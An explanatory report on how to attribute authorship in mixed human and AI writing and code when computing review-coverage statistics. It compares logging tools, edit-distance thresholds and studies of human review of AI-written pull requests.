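# Attributing authorship in mixed human and AI work for oversight statistics

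## Why mixed human and AI work is hard to count

Organisations that let AI systems write letters, reports or software may want to know how much of that output a person has checked. Oversight statistics are the figures that answer this, and the simplest of them is review coverage, the share of AI-produced work that a person has reviewed:

Review coverage = reviewed AI items ÷ all AI items

If an AI system drafts 200 letters in a month and staff read 150 of them before they go out, coverage is 75%. This calculation works when each letter has a single author, but it is harder to apply to mixed work, meaning an output to which both a person and an AI system contributed text or code. If a clerk rewrote half of one of those letters, whoever compiles the figure has to decide whether the letter still counts as AI work and belongs in the denominator and, separately, whether the rewriting counts as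 review and puts the letter in the numerator.

Those two decisions can move the figure a long way. Take a made-up team that in one month produces 40 documents written wholly by AI, plus 20 AI drafts that the people who asked for them then edited. Colleagues read 20 of the 40, and nobody but the editors looked at the 20 drafts. If the edited drafts are human work, coverage is 20/40, or 50%. If they are AI work and editing is not reviewing, it is 20/60, or 33%. If they are AI work and editing is reviewing, it is 40/60, or 67%. (Counting the edits as reviews while also dropping the drafts from the denominator gives 40/40, which is double counting: one human act used as authorship and again as review.)

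The gap between the 33% and the 67% equals the share of mixed items among all AI items, as it would for any team whose mixed items get no other review. If nine in ten AI items are mixed, the choice of rule changes coverage by 90 percentage points, and what colleagues actually read hardly affects the figure.

### Where the fraction comes from

Review coverage is older than AI-written code. Most of the evidence still comes from software, so this report uses a few programming terms. Programmers save their work in commits, which are stored sets of changes to a project's files, each with the author's name, the date and a short note. To get commits into the team's shared code, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read, comment on, and approve or reject. It is like a draft circulated for comment before the official version of a document changes. Merging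 adds the changes to the shared code.

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, defined coverage as "the proportion of changes that have been code reviewed" and measured it for four releases of three open-source projects. Coverage ranged from 39% in VTK, a graphics toolkit, to 98% in one release of Qt, a framework for building applications. They had to drop Android because they could link only 2% of its changes to a review.

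They also measured participation, meaning how involved the reviewers were, separately from coverage. In their models, low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per software component after release, and low participation with up to five. Coverage added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. So coverage was a rough guide to quality even in 2014, when researchers could assume that a person had written each change and that a different member of the team had criticised it. Researchers compiling statistics on oversight of AI can't make either assumption.

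### The two directions of mixing

Mixed work can start with a draft from the AI or from a person. In an everyday example of the first case, a housing officer asks a chatbot for a letter to a tenant about a late repair. She corrects the date, deletes a promise that her office cannot keep, softens the ending and sends it. She is the requester, the person who asked the AI for the work and who usually edits or submits it. Because she edited the letter after the AI wrote it, she could have caught an error anywhere in it. Comparing the two versions would show that she changed three lines, but not whether she read the other twenty.

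In the second case, a person writes the draft and the AI revises it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives examples from undergraduates, one of whom pasted in a sentence about shooting hoops at the local park and asked for a better one. While drafting, even a careful writer cannot check words that the AI will add later, so a passage that a person first wrote may end up with wording that nobody has read.

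This second direction, in which AI revises a human's draft, is common but easy to overlook, because the term "AI-generated" suggests that a machine wrote the draft and a human corrected it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify messages from roughly 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked the chatbot to modify text that the user supplied, and writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. The two-thirds figure somewhat overstates how often AI revises human prose, because it includes requests for criticism and translation, and because some of the supplied text may itself have come from an AI. The sample excluded business accounts.

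People and AI often pass work back and forth. The students' editing requests tended to come in "long iterative sequences", with the same passage going between student and chatbot many times. Code also goes back and forth. In each round of review, a reviewer comments on a pull request, the author revises it, and the reviewer looks again. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

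After several rounds of revision, it is harder to tell who wrote the work and whether a person reviewed it. A sentence may have an AI's structure, a person's verb and an AI's punctuation. A comment such as "handle the empty case too" is both a judgement on the last version and an instruction for the next. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments that people left on pull requests. They found that 26% of comments on AI-written pull requests were commands to an AI agent (a system that carries out coding tasks on its own), compared with under 2% on human-written ones in the same projects. Most of the rest fell into a broad category for human review, which also included remarks like "thanks" and "done". If the agent revises its code after the last human comment, the record shows a human review even though the final version contains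 lines that no reviewer saw.

### Who did the checking

The housing officer asked for the letter, edited it and sent it. If her reading was a check, it was a self-review, which is a check by someone who requested the work or helped to produce it. An independent review is a check by a person who neither requested, wrote nor edited the work. GitHub, a website where many programmers store code and discuss pull requests, makes this distinction in its rules. According to its page *Review output from Copilot*, someone who asks Copilot, the site's AI assistant, for a pull request may approve the result, but in projects that require approvals, their approval does not count toward the required number. Another reviewer has to approve the pull request before it is merged.

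*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the distinction matters. The researchers collected the pull requests of 2,860 GitHub projects in which both agents and people had written code, and worked out who had taken part in reviewing the merged pull requests in the average project.

| Who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
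|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author (for agents, the person who invoked the agent) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Coverage, meaning any human review at all, is similar for aglents' pull requests (65.5%) and people's (69.5%). The rate of independent review for agent pull requests depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the person who invoked it is the author, and adding the last two rows gives an independent check on 25.4% of agent pull requests, against 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to 65.5%, well above the human rate. Agarwal and colleagues call both readings defensible. Under the definition of independent review given above, the lower figure is right because the requester is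 never independent.

Their columns also contain mixed work that they could not separate out. They sorted pull requests by traces such as the names of accounts and branches (working copies of the code), so a pull request that a person opened after accepting pages of AI suggestions went into the human column.

A reviewer may also be a machine. Duma and colleagues found a recorded review on 39% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, but most of those had been reviewed only by AI agents. Only 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded review by a person. That is far below the 65.5% in the other study, partly because Duma and colleagues pooled all pull requests, which lets the busiest projects dominate, while Agarwal and colleagues averaged over projects and accepted the requester's own comments as review. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators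 have been able to let Copilot approve pull requests since September 2026, though the setting is off by default, so a count of approvals is no longer a reliable count of human checks.

### Why the matter has grown

None of this mattered much while AI wrote little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude authored more than 80% of its merged code, counted in lines, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A bad rule for mixed work distorts a figure few people need when AI writes 3% of the code, but it determines what the company can claim about most of its code when AI writes 80%. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code they used to type, so people presumably contributed to much of that 80%. The figure doesn't measure how much of the code they changed or read.

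The volume of code has also risen. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck. GitHub reported about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. A team that is short of reviewers has an incentive to count edits as reviews, because doing so raises review coverage without anyone reading more code.

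### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Even a perfectly counted coverage figure does not show whether the checking is enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem in proposing 14 metrics on how far AI has taken over AI research and development. It defines oversight as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI outputs for errors. The paper calls the amount of oversight that the process needs "oversight demand", and the difference between that and the amount achieved the "oversight gap". The capacity for oversight is also different from the amount achieved, because a company with plenty of expert staff may still skip the checking to save money or time.

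Review coverage helps measure how much oversight a team achieves, but not how much it needs. A team could keep its coverage at 80% for two years and still fall behind if the AI's work became harder to follow or the decisions based on it became more important.

Metric 9 in Chan and colleagues' list, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", assesses the gap through its results. A company would randomly sample its AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests and analyses of experimental data. For each output, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects, including how serious they were and when they were found. It could then compare defect rates across levels of oversight. If defects become more frequent while the level of review stays the same, demand for oversight has probably gone up. This makes Metric 9 more informative than coverage,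 but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

They acknowledge its weaknesses. "Human review" may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another, which makes the two hard to compare. Existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. In practice, outputs will be partly human-written and partly AI-generated, so organisations may need to build systems that track which portions came from an AI. They cite as an example a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

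That admission deserves more than a few lines, because mixed work can distort the metric in several ways. If a requester's light edit counts as a review, defects in lightly edited drafts are counted in the reviewed group, and careful review looks less effective than it is. If the person editing introduces a defect, it is still attributed to the AI unless someone has tracked who wrote which portions. Tracking this would help with attribution and with the denominator, but it would do little for the numerator, since a label showing that an AI wrote lines 10 to 40 doesn't show whether anyone read them.

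### Four views on attribution

Few people have argued for a general way to attribute mixed work, but the tools, policies and papers that deal with it imply four. The first, which some toolmakers follow, is to have software log who or what produced each passage as it is written, so that nobody has to guess afterwards. The second goes by the amount of editing, so that a draft changes from AI work to human work, or the reverse, once a set share of it has changed. The third treats the person who answers for the work as its author, however much of it an AI typed. The fourth keeps separate records of who contributed what and who checked it, instead of putting each item in a single class.

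## The view that authorship should be recorded as the work is written

Several makers of coding and writing software log who produced each passage as it is written, because finished text does not show who wrote it. A line of code such as `let x = 2;` is the same whether a programmer or an AI typed it. Anyone who opens the file later can only guess, and the line is too short for even a good detector to classify. Git AI, a free tool that tracks AI-written code, calls detection an "anti-pattern", programmers' term for a popular but bad solution. Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant, presents its Authorship feature as a record of the writing process and not as AI detection.

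Asking people afterwards doesn't work well either. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that any AI involvement made people worse at recalling whether something had come from them or from the AI, especially when the idea came from one and the wording from the other. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers for *Choose Your Own Adventure*. One tended to forget what they had done after long stretches with an AI coding tool, and another found it annoying when AI code was interleaved with their own unsaved work. The sample is small, and one of the eight didn't much care where code came from as long as it worked.

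Logging software avoids the problem because it has the text before and after each change, and it can run unattended. *SWE-chat* (2026), a research dataset, contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects, with line-by-line authorship for the resulting commits. The developers had all opted in to public logging, so they are early adopters and may not be typical.

The best argument for logging, though, is that a complete log does not tie anyone to one theory of authorship. If it holds every edit in order, a statistician can change the attribution rule later and recompute the figures, which isn't possible if an organisation stored only "AI" or "human" for each document. In practice, most tools reduce the sequence to a label for each line, so they need a rule for lines that both a person and an AI have worked on.

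### How Git AI assigns a line

Git AI is an add-on to Git, the program that stores a project's commits, and according to its website it is now part of OpenAI. It began when one of its makers wondered how much of his own code came from AI. According to the announcement of version 1.0, the dashboards of two coding tools counted the lines the tools had inserted, but the totals were far from the number of lines he had added to his projects. Inserted lines include code that the programmer deletes a minute later, so Git AI tracks each line until it is committed and afterward.

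The process Git AI describes has five steps:

1. A coding agent is about to edit a file. A hook, which is a command that runs automatically at a set moment, makes Git AI take a snapshot. Git AI compares it with the previous snapshot and assigns every difference to the person.
2. The agent makes its edit.
3. A second hook triggers another snapshot. Git AI assigns whatever changed since step 1 to the AI, and notes which agent and model made the change.
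4. The person edits by hand or gives the agent another instruction, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the programmer commits, Git AI condenses the snapshots into a list of line numbers for each AI session. It attaches the list to the commit as a Git note, a piece of text that accompanies a commit without altering it.

Step 1 credits the person with whatever no agent reported, so its attributions are only as reliable as the hooks. Git AI's *Changelog* mentions agent updates that silently left AI edits untracked. Current versions also have an "unknown" class for lines not attributed to a known person or an AI.

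The finished note is very short. In one sample, it attributes lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file to one session, and lines 9 and 22–30 to a second. The second session may have rewritten an existing line 9 or inserted a new one. The note alone doesn't show which, because it contains neither the old wording nor the order of the edits.

To find out later who wrote a line, Git AI uses Git's standard "blame" command to find the commit that last changed it, then reads that commit's note. Programmers often combine or reorder commits, which creates new commits without notes, so Git AI also transfers the attributions to the new commits. This line-by-line record is much more detailed than a tag that a programmer adds to a commit message by hand, which covers the whole commit and may reflect who takes responsibility more than who wrote what.

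### What happened to 29 lines

Git AI's README gives sample statistics for a commit with 28 lines added by people and 76 added by AI, 47 of which were "accepted". The commit therefore includes 29 AI lines that apparently weren't accepted.

The 29 lines count as AI work. The commit added 104 lines, which is 28 plus 76, so the 29 must be among the 76. Git AI's *OTEL Events*, a page from late 2025 on exporting these figures, defines AI additions as accepted lines plus "mixed" lines, which an AI wrote and a person then edited. By that definition, the 29 lines are AI drafts with human edits.

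The sample figures are less reliable than the definition. In another copy of the page, Git AI shows the same 76 and 47 with 5 mixed lines, but 47 and 5 add up to 52, not 76. The numbers are presumably made up for illustration, so they don't show how much AI code people edit.

Git AI has since changed its categories so that every added line is human, AI or unknown, according to its *CLI Reference*. "Accepted" still means AI lines committed without human edits, but the page describes this number as "currently equal to" all AI additions. The sample in Git AI's *Commit Stats* is consistent with this, with 8 human lines, 4 unknown and 81 AI, all 81 of them accepted. The older sample couldn't occur under these definitions. Git AI now logs lines as human if a person edits them between agent runs, so the 29 lines would presumably move to the human column. The AI share of the same commit would then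 fall from 73% (76 of 104) to 45% (47 of 104).

Git AI's *Data Schema*, which covers the version for teams, still lists the mixed class, along with a count of AI lines that a person overrode. Anyone comparing a team's AI share across 2025 and 2026 would have to check which definition each figure is based on.

### Three rules for the same ten lines

A first-writer rule attributes a passage to whoever first wrote it, regardless of later changes, while a last-writer rule attributes it to whoever changed it last. A third rule treats a whole piece as AI work if any part of it came from an AI. The short function below, which calculates a fee for late rent, shows how much the results of these rules differ.

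```
def late_fee(days, rent):
	if days <= 5:
		return 0
	rate = 2
	fee = days * rate
	limit = rent * 0.1
	if fee > limit:
		fee = limit
	fee = round(fee, 2)
	return fee
```

The table gives the number of lines that count as AI work in four possible histories of the function.

| What happened | First-writer rule | Last-writer rule | Any AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes all ten lines, a person rewrites three | 10 | 7 | 10 |
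| AI writes all ten, a person indents each by one tab | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A person writes all ten, an AI deletes the `=` in line 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| A person writes all ten, an AI indents each by one tab | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The second row is realistic. When a programmer moves the function inside a larger block of code, each line needs one more tab, a single character, at the start. Under a strict last-writer rule, those ten keystrokes turn AI code into human code, even though the function works exactly as before and the programmer may not have read it. In the fourth row, an AI becomes the author of a person's code by tidying its layout.

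A last-writer rule can make review coverage meaningless. Suppose an AI writes 100 lines and colleagues review 40 of them, so coverage is 40%. If the requesters then change one character in each of the other 60 lines, the rule no longer counts those lines as AI-written. Coverage rises to 40 out of 40, or 100%.

A first-writer rule resists that, but it fails when the AI revises a person's draft. In the third row, the AI's deletion means that a tenant who is exactly five days late now pays a fee. The rule still counts the line as human, so a statistic on the review of AI work leaves it out. Chatterji and colleagues found that users commonly ask for revisions of their own text, so this is a large gap.

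Counting work as AI work if AI did any part of it catches both cases. But once people use AI on almost all their work, it also catches almost everything, and the label no longer helps a reviewer decide where to look. The number of AI lines also depends on the unit. The third row has one AI line if each line is counted separately, but 500 if the unit is a 500-line pull request, because one deleted character is enough to label the whole request.

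### Which rules the tools apply

Agent Blame, a tool from the software company Mesa, follows a last-writer rule when people edit AI code. Varadarajan (2026) explains in *Agent Blame* that the tool computes a hash of each line an agent adds. A hash is a short code derived from the line's characters, and it changes if any of them change. When the programmer commits, the tool labels lines with matching hashes as AI. If the programmer has changed `rate = 2` to `rate = 3`, the hashes don't match and the line counts as human. A second hash ignores spaces and tabs, so indenting a line does not remove the label. Varadarajan says missing some AI lines is deliberate, because he considers it worse to label a person's work as AI than to overlook some AI work.

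A similar tool, whogitit, has a separate class for AI lines that a person edited before the commit, named "AIModified" in its *Core Concepts*. In the code of version 0.2.0, whogitit keeps an edited line in this class if its similarity to the AI's original scores at least 0.6 out of 1. Otherwise, whogitit labels it as human.

Git AI, Agent Blame and whogitit differ over what a person's edit does to an AI line, but they treat an AI's edit to a person's line alike:

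| Tool | A person changes one digit in an AI line | An AI changes one digit in a person's line |
|---|---|---|
| Git AI (current) | Human | AI |
| Agent Blame | Human | AI |
| whogitit | AIModified | AI |

The second-column entry for Git AI comes from an example in its documentation. A programmer wrote `let x = 1;`, the AI in the Cursor editor changed the 1 to a 2, and Git AI attributed the line to Cursor. The entries for the other two tools follow from how they work. Agent Blame stores the hash of every line an agent adds, which would include a new version of an old line, and whogitit has no class for human lines that an AI modified.

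The tools also treat formatting unevenly. In late 2025 Git AI listed as a known limitation that formatting software could cause AI code to be recorded as human. It has since fixed this and now states that formatting "will not change attribution to human". That statement doesn't cover an agent reformatting a person's code. whogitit counts the spaces at the start of a line when it checks whether the line existed before the AI session, so an AI that only indents a person's line would be recorded as its author.

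The makers of two of these tools also describe edited lines as reviewed. Varadarajan writes that reworked AI output is "human-authored and reviewed" as far as the project is concerned, and whogitit's documentation describes its AIModified class as a way to identify code that someone "reviewed and refined". Neither tool records whether anyone read the code. In whogitit, indenting an AI line by one tab puts it in the AIModified class. A team that took Varadarajan's phrase literally in its statistics would count the same edit twice, once to remove the line from the AI total and once as its review.

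The research tool Tracybot (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) applies the first-writer rule when a developer makes small changes to AI code, such as renaming something, but removes the AI's attribution after a major rewrite. The researchers showed 24 people, most with no more than two years' experience, screenshots of five cases. In four of the cases, more than 83% agreed with the attribution. But participants found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for AI code that a developer had later modified, and asked for layers of authorship.

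GitKraken, which makes tools for Git users, comes closest to counting any AI involvement. Its *AI-Assisted Percentage* counts a commit as AI-assisted if the developer prompted Claude within a set time of making it. The percentage then includes every changed line in an AI-assisted pull request, even those the developer typed. A commit could apparently count even if the developer asked Claude a question and ignored the answer. People reading a dashboard could easily confuse "AI-assisted" with "AI-written", which is a stronger claim.

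### Agent Trace and the "mixed" label

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for these records, designed so that one company's software can read what another's has logged. Cursor published it as a draft in January 2026. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported early support from Git AI and two coding agents, Cline and OpenCode, and recommended that teams using agents assess tools built on the format.

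A trace record needs a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files. Each file comes with the AI conversations that contributed to it, and each conversation with the ranges of lines it produced. In Cursor's sample, lines 42 to 67 of a file came from the model Claude Opus 4.5. The sample also has a link to the conversation and a hash of those lines, so that software can find them again if someone moves them. (The draft has rough edges. The sample's version number is 0.1.0, which the format's own rules would reject because they allow only two-part numbers.)

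A record can give each conversation, or each range of lines, one of four contributor types:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `human` | A developer wrote the code directly |
| `ai` | An AI generated it |
| `mixed` | A person edited AI output, or an AI edited human code |
| `unknown` | Nobody can determine the origin |

The contributor field is optional, so a record can be valid without any of the four values. Cursor recommends finding who wrote a line by looking up the commit that last changed it and then the trace for that commit. In effect, this credits the line to the last commit that changed it, and "mixed" can be used when both a human and an AI contributed within that commit.

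The label "mixed" is a problem because it covers opposite histories. Suppose an AI wrote `rate = 2` in the rent function, and a housing officer who knew the right figure changed it to 3. Suppose a person also wrote `if days <= 5:` and an AI deleted the equals sign. Both lines are "mixed", but a person made the last change to the first and presumably looked at it, while an AI made the last change to the second and possibly no one has seen it.

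Anyone compiling review coverage would want to distinguish these two lines, because they might give the first some credit as self-review but would have no reason to give the second any. If a month's records label 100 lines as mixed, a person could have written the final wording of any number of them, from 0 to 100.

The rest of the record helps a little. Someone with enough time could reconstruct the order of events from the linked conversation, provided the link still works. A toolmaker could store the order in the free-form part of the record, but other companies' tools wouldn't look for it there. The contributor field can hold an AI model's name but not a person's, so it can't show whether the editor was the requester or an independent colleague. Splitting "mixed" into two types would be an easy improvement, but it would not be enough for a line that a person and an AI each revised several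 times. In that case, only the full sequence of edits shows which wording a person saw.

### Logs for prose, pictures and video

Grammarly Authorship does for essays roughly what Git AI does for code. It runs inside Google Docs and Microsoft Word and sorts text as it enters the document. When Authorship launched in 2024, Grammarly listed categories for text typed by a person, generated by an AI, modified with generative AI, pasted from a known or unknown source, and corrected by a spelling or grammar checker. According to an instructor's guide to Grammarly Authorship, the tool recognises pasted text by accessing the clipboard, where the computer stores copied text.

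In its help pages, Grammarly separates AI-generated text from text that the user typed and then rephrased with its AI. whogitit has no class for the second category, AI-edited human writing. It does have one for AI text that a person then edited, which is missing from the launch list. Each company seems to have named the kind of mixing it expected from its customers.

In *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025), a writer for the website Plagiarism Today reports testing Authorship on one of his own articles. It classed 95% of the text as human-written: 92% typed directly and 3% typed and then corrected for spelling or grammar. Another 2% was a quotation from a news story. The last 3%, classed as "unknown", was his opening sentence, which he had brought in from another editor where Authorship was switched off. So a log of this kind covers only what happens while it is running. It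 also records how text was entered, not who composed it, so if a student retyped a chatbot's paragraph by hand, the log would record it as typed.

According to Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025), the early version of the report showed any text that had gone through Grammarly's "Humanizer", an AI rewriting tool, in green under "Typed by a Human", with a smaller line stating that Grammarly's AI had rephrased it. The first-writer rule would justify that label for a sentence the student had typed, but no rule would justify it for one pasted from a chatbot and then "humanized". Grammarly fixed the problem by changing how the report presents rewritten text, which suggests that the underlying log was sound and the summary was misleading.

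For pictures and video, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard known to the public as Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a manifest to the file, which lists how the file came about, such as that someone created, opened or edited it. A digital signature on the manifest reveals later tampering. If another program changes the picture, it can add a new manifest that refers to the old one.

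C2PA manifests can record the origin of material using "digital source types" from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The code `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means a generative AI model made the content. `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` means someone combined AI-generated material with other material, for example by having a model fill in part of a photograph. Other codes cover edits that people make with non-generative tools.

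On its own, the composite code has the same weakness as "mixed" in Agent Trace. It fits both a news photograph in which an AI replaced the sky and an AI-generated street into which a designer pasted a real person. But C2PA also attaches source types to particular actions and keeps references to earlier versions of the file. If every program used on the file supports the format, the manifests can show that the photograph came first and the AI's sky second, an order that a single label for mixed work doesn't record.

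## The view that the amount of editing should decide

Suppose a housing officer asks an AI for a letter about a late repair, dislikes the result and rewrites everything except the address and greeting. Few people would call it the AI's letter. If it is still counted as AI work because a log shows that an AI wrote the first draft, the statistics overstate how much AI work the office produces, and a colleague who checks the letter for AI mistakes will mostly be reading the officer's own words. Likewise, a student who lets an AI rewrite every line of an essay can't fairly claim that the AI only helped.

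On this view, a text keeps its first author after a few changes and gets a new one after a thorough rewrite, with authorship a matter of degree in between. People treat human editors in much the same way, thanking a proofreader in the book but regarding a ghostwriter as its writer. EU law has a version of the idea in an exemption for AI tools that only help with standard editing. The simplest way to apply the view is a threshold rule, which assigns the text to a new author once the edits reach a set cut-off, such as half the text.

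Measuring the amount of editing also copes with AI paraphrases, which line-by-line logs handle badly. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, point out that if a person writes one paragraph and an AI writes the next, every word has a single author. But if an AI paraphrases the person's paragraph, the ideas are the person's and the wording is the AI's, even if the AI has replaced every word with a synonym. That paragraph would count as 100% human under a first-writer rule and 100% AI under a last-writer rule. Thai and colleagues argue that no word-by-word label fits such a text, so they measure how much the AI changed instead.

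This view is also practical to apply, because anyone who has kept the AI's draft and the final version can compare them without having logged anything in between.

### Counting the edits

Most of these measures start from edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. The best-known form, Levenshtein distance, allows three kinds of change: inserting a character, deleting one, or substituting one for another. Since ten changes mean more in a text message than in a long report, researchers usually divide by length:

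Normalised distance = Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text

The result runs from 0, for identical texts, to 1, for texts with nothing in common.

A program finds the distance by working up from the beginnings of the two texts. Call D(i, j) the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. It is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, if the last step is a deletion
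- D(i, j−1) + 1, if the last step is an insertion
- D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two latest characters differ and one has to replace the other

Once the program reaches the end of both texts, it has the distance between them.

The same calculation works on larger units. *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation* (2024) compared code from GitHub Copilot with code developers had written and counted the changes in tokens, the names, numbers and symbols that make up a line of code.

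Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. If someone moves a seven-word sentence from the end of a 70-word leaflet to the top, a word-level count gives seven deletions and seven insertions, or 20% of the leaflet. Machine translation researchers wanted to measure how much correction a translation needed without counting a moved phrase that heavily. Their measure, translation edit rate, counts each inserted, deleted or substituted word as one edit, and counts moving a block of words as one edit, however long the block is. Moving the sentence is then 1 edit in 70 words, or about 1%. The rate is the number of edits divided by the length of the reference text, which for an edited draft is the corrected version.

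*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) argues for plain Levenshtein distance, which it describes as directly correlated with the effort of correcting a prediction. But that distance mostly reflects the effort of typing. A programmer may take an hour to find one wrong digit and a second to change it. Levenshtein distance is also a metric in the mathematical sense, so the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. This is a drawback for oversight, because a person who corrects an AI's draft and an AI that undoes all the corrections get the same score.

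### Small edits that matter and large ones that don't

A leaflet contains the sentence "The dose is 50 mg twice daily." An editor changes "50 mg" to "5 mg". The change deletes 1 of the sentence's 30 characters, an edit distance of about 3%, but reduces the dose to a tenth.

The late-fee function in the previous section contains the line `fee = round(fee, 2)`. If a programmer who prefers the name `charge` renames the variable throughout the function, the line becomes `charge = round(charge, 2)`. The function works exactly as before, but the line has changed by 40%.

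| Edit | Characters | Words or tokens | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" becomes "5 mg" | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | A tenth of the dose |
| `fee` becomes `charge` | 10 of 25 (40%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | None |

Counting in words or tokens narrows the gap but leaves the two edits in the wrong order of importance.

A defender of the view can reply that the amount of editing is meant to measure authorship, not importance. It's true that someone who corrects a dose hasn't written the sentence, and 3% is a fair measure of their share. But an oversight statistic uses authorship to decide which work needs a check. If a nurse wrote the sentence and an AI deleted the zero while tidying the leaflet, any threshold above 3% classes the sentence as human, and the statistic leaves out the AI's change, as it does under the first-writer rule.

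### A share of which text?

Anyone setting a threshold, such as 50%, first has to decide what it is a percentage of. Suppose an AI writes 100 lines. A person deletes 60 of them and adds 20, so the final text has 60 lines, 40 of them from the AI. With a 50% threshold, the work counts as human if the measure is how much of the AI's draft survives (40%), but as the AI's if the measure is how much of the final text the AI wrote (67%).

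Published measures use different baselines. Normalised Levenshtein distance divides by the longer text, which in this case is the draft, and translation edit rate divides by the final text. A study of Dramatron, an AI tool for writing scripts, divided by the length of the AI's original output, according to an excerpt in *Exploring Quantitative Metrics for Text Editing*. Here are several ways to score the 100 lines, assuming that the person's 20 new lines took the place of 20 deleted ones:

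| Measure | Calculation | Result | Author at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the draft that survives | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% | Human |
| AI share of the final text | 40 ÷ 60 | 67% | AI |
| Edits ÷ longer text | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% changed | Human |
| Edits ÷ final text | 60 ÷ 60 | 100% changed | Human |

The last figure would have been even higher if the person had added the new lines somewhere else, because that would take 80 edits (60 deletions and 20 insertions), or 133% of the final text.

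The answers also conflict when a text grows. If a person keeps all 100 lines of the AI's draft and adds 150 of their own, the whole draft survives but makes up only 40% of the result.

The AI share of the final text seems the best baseline for review coverage. Review coverage is about the AI work that an organisation uses, and nobody needs to check lines that a person has already deleted. The share of the AI's draft that survives editing shows how much of the AI's work people reject. This helps when choosing an AI tool, but it is of little use for working out what still needs reading.

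### Where the thresholds come from

An early cut-off comes from GitHub. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, studied Copilot when it mainly suggested how to finish the code a programmer was typing. They called an accepted suggestion "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance from the original was below 33%. These are the averages for about 2,000 users:

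| Time since the user accepted the suggestion | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged or better |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

The choice of cut-off would make a large difference to how many suggestions are attributed to the AI. If changing one character were enough to stop a suggestion counting as the AI's, 54% of accepted suggestions would no longer count after ten minutes. If the cut-off were a 33% change, the figure would be only 24%.

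Ziegler and colleagues wanted such a category because a long suggestion that needs a few edits may still be useful, but they don't explain why they set the threshold at 33% rather than 20% or 50%. They weren't studying authorship, and the only human judgement they compared the category with was how productive users felt. The share of suggestions still mostly unchanged after ten minutes had almost no correlation with perceived productivity (0.04, against 0.24 for the share of suggestions that users accepted). Nobody asked the programmers whether a suggestion they had changed by a third still seemed like Copilot's work. The average suggestion was also only about 53 characters long, so 33% of it is about 17 characters, which is very different from 33% of a ten-page report.

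They were also unsure how long to wait. They expected a suggestion to become "simply part of the code" at some point, after which nobody would attribute further changes to Copilot. A threshold rule for documents has the same problem, since a text that is mostly the AI's on Monday may be mostly a person's by Friday.

whogitit, the code-tracking tool with a class for AI lines that a person edited, compares three versions of a file. According to whogitit's *Introduction*, these are the file before the AI's first edit, the file after each AI edit, and the file that the programmer commits. Lines from before the session count as original, and lines that match the AI's version but not the original count as AI. For each line that matches neither, the tool looks for the most similar line in the AI's version. To get the similarity score, whogitit finds the longest series of characters that occurs in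 both lines in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the longer line. This is the score that has to reach 0.6 for a line to count as edited AI work and not as human.

The renamed line shows how arbitrary the result can be. `fee = round(fee, 2)` and `charge = round(charge, 2)` have 15 characters in common, and the longer line has 25. That gives exactly 0.6, so the line remains an edited AI line. If the programmer had chosen `penalty` as the new name, the longer line would have 27 characters, the score would be 0.56, and the line would be human. A long comment has the same effect. If someone adds "# per cent of the rent" after `rate = 2`, the new line is more than twice as long as the old one and counts as human, although the AI's instruction is still there in full. (whogitit then adjusts some labels by looking at neighbouring lines, which might rescue a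 few of these.)

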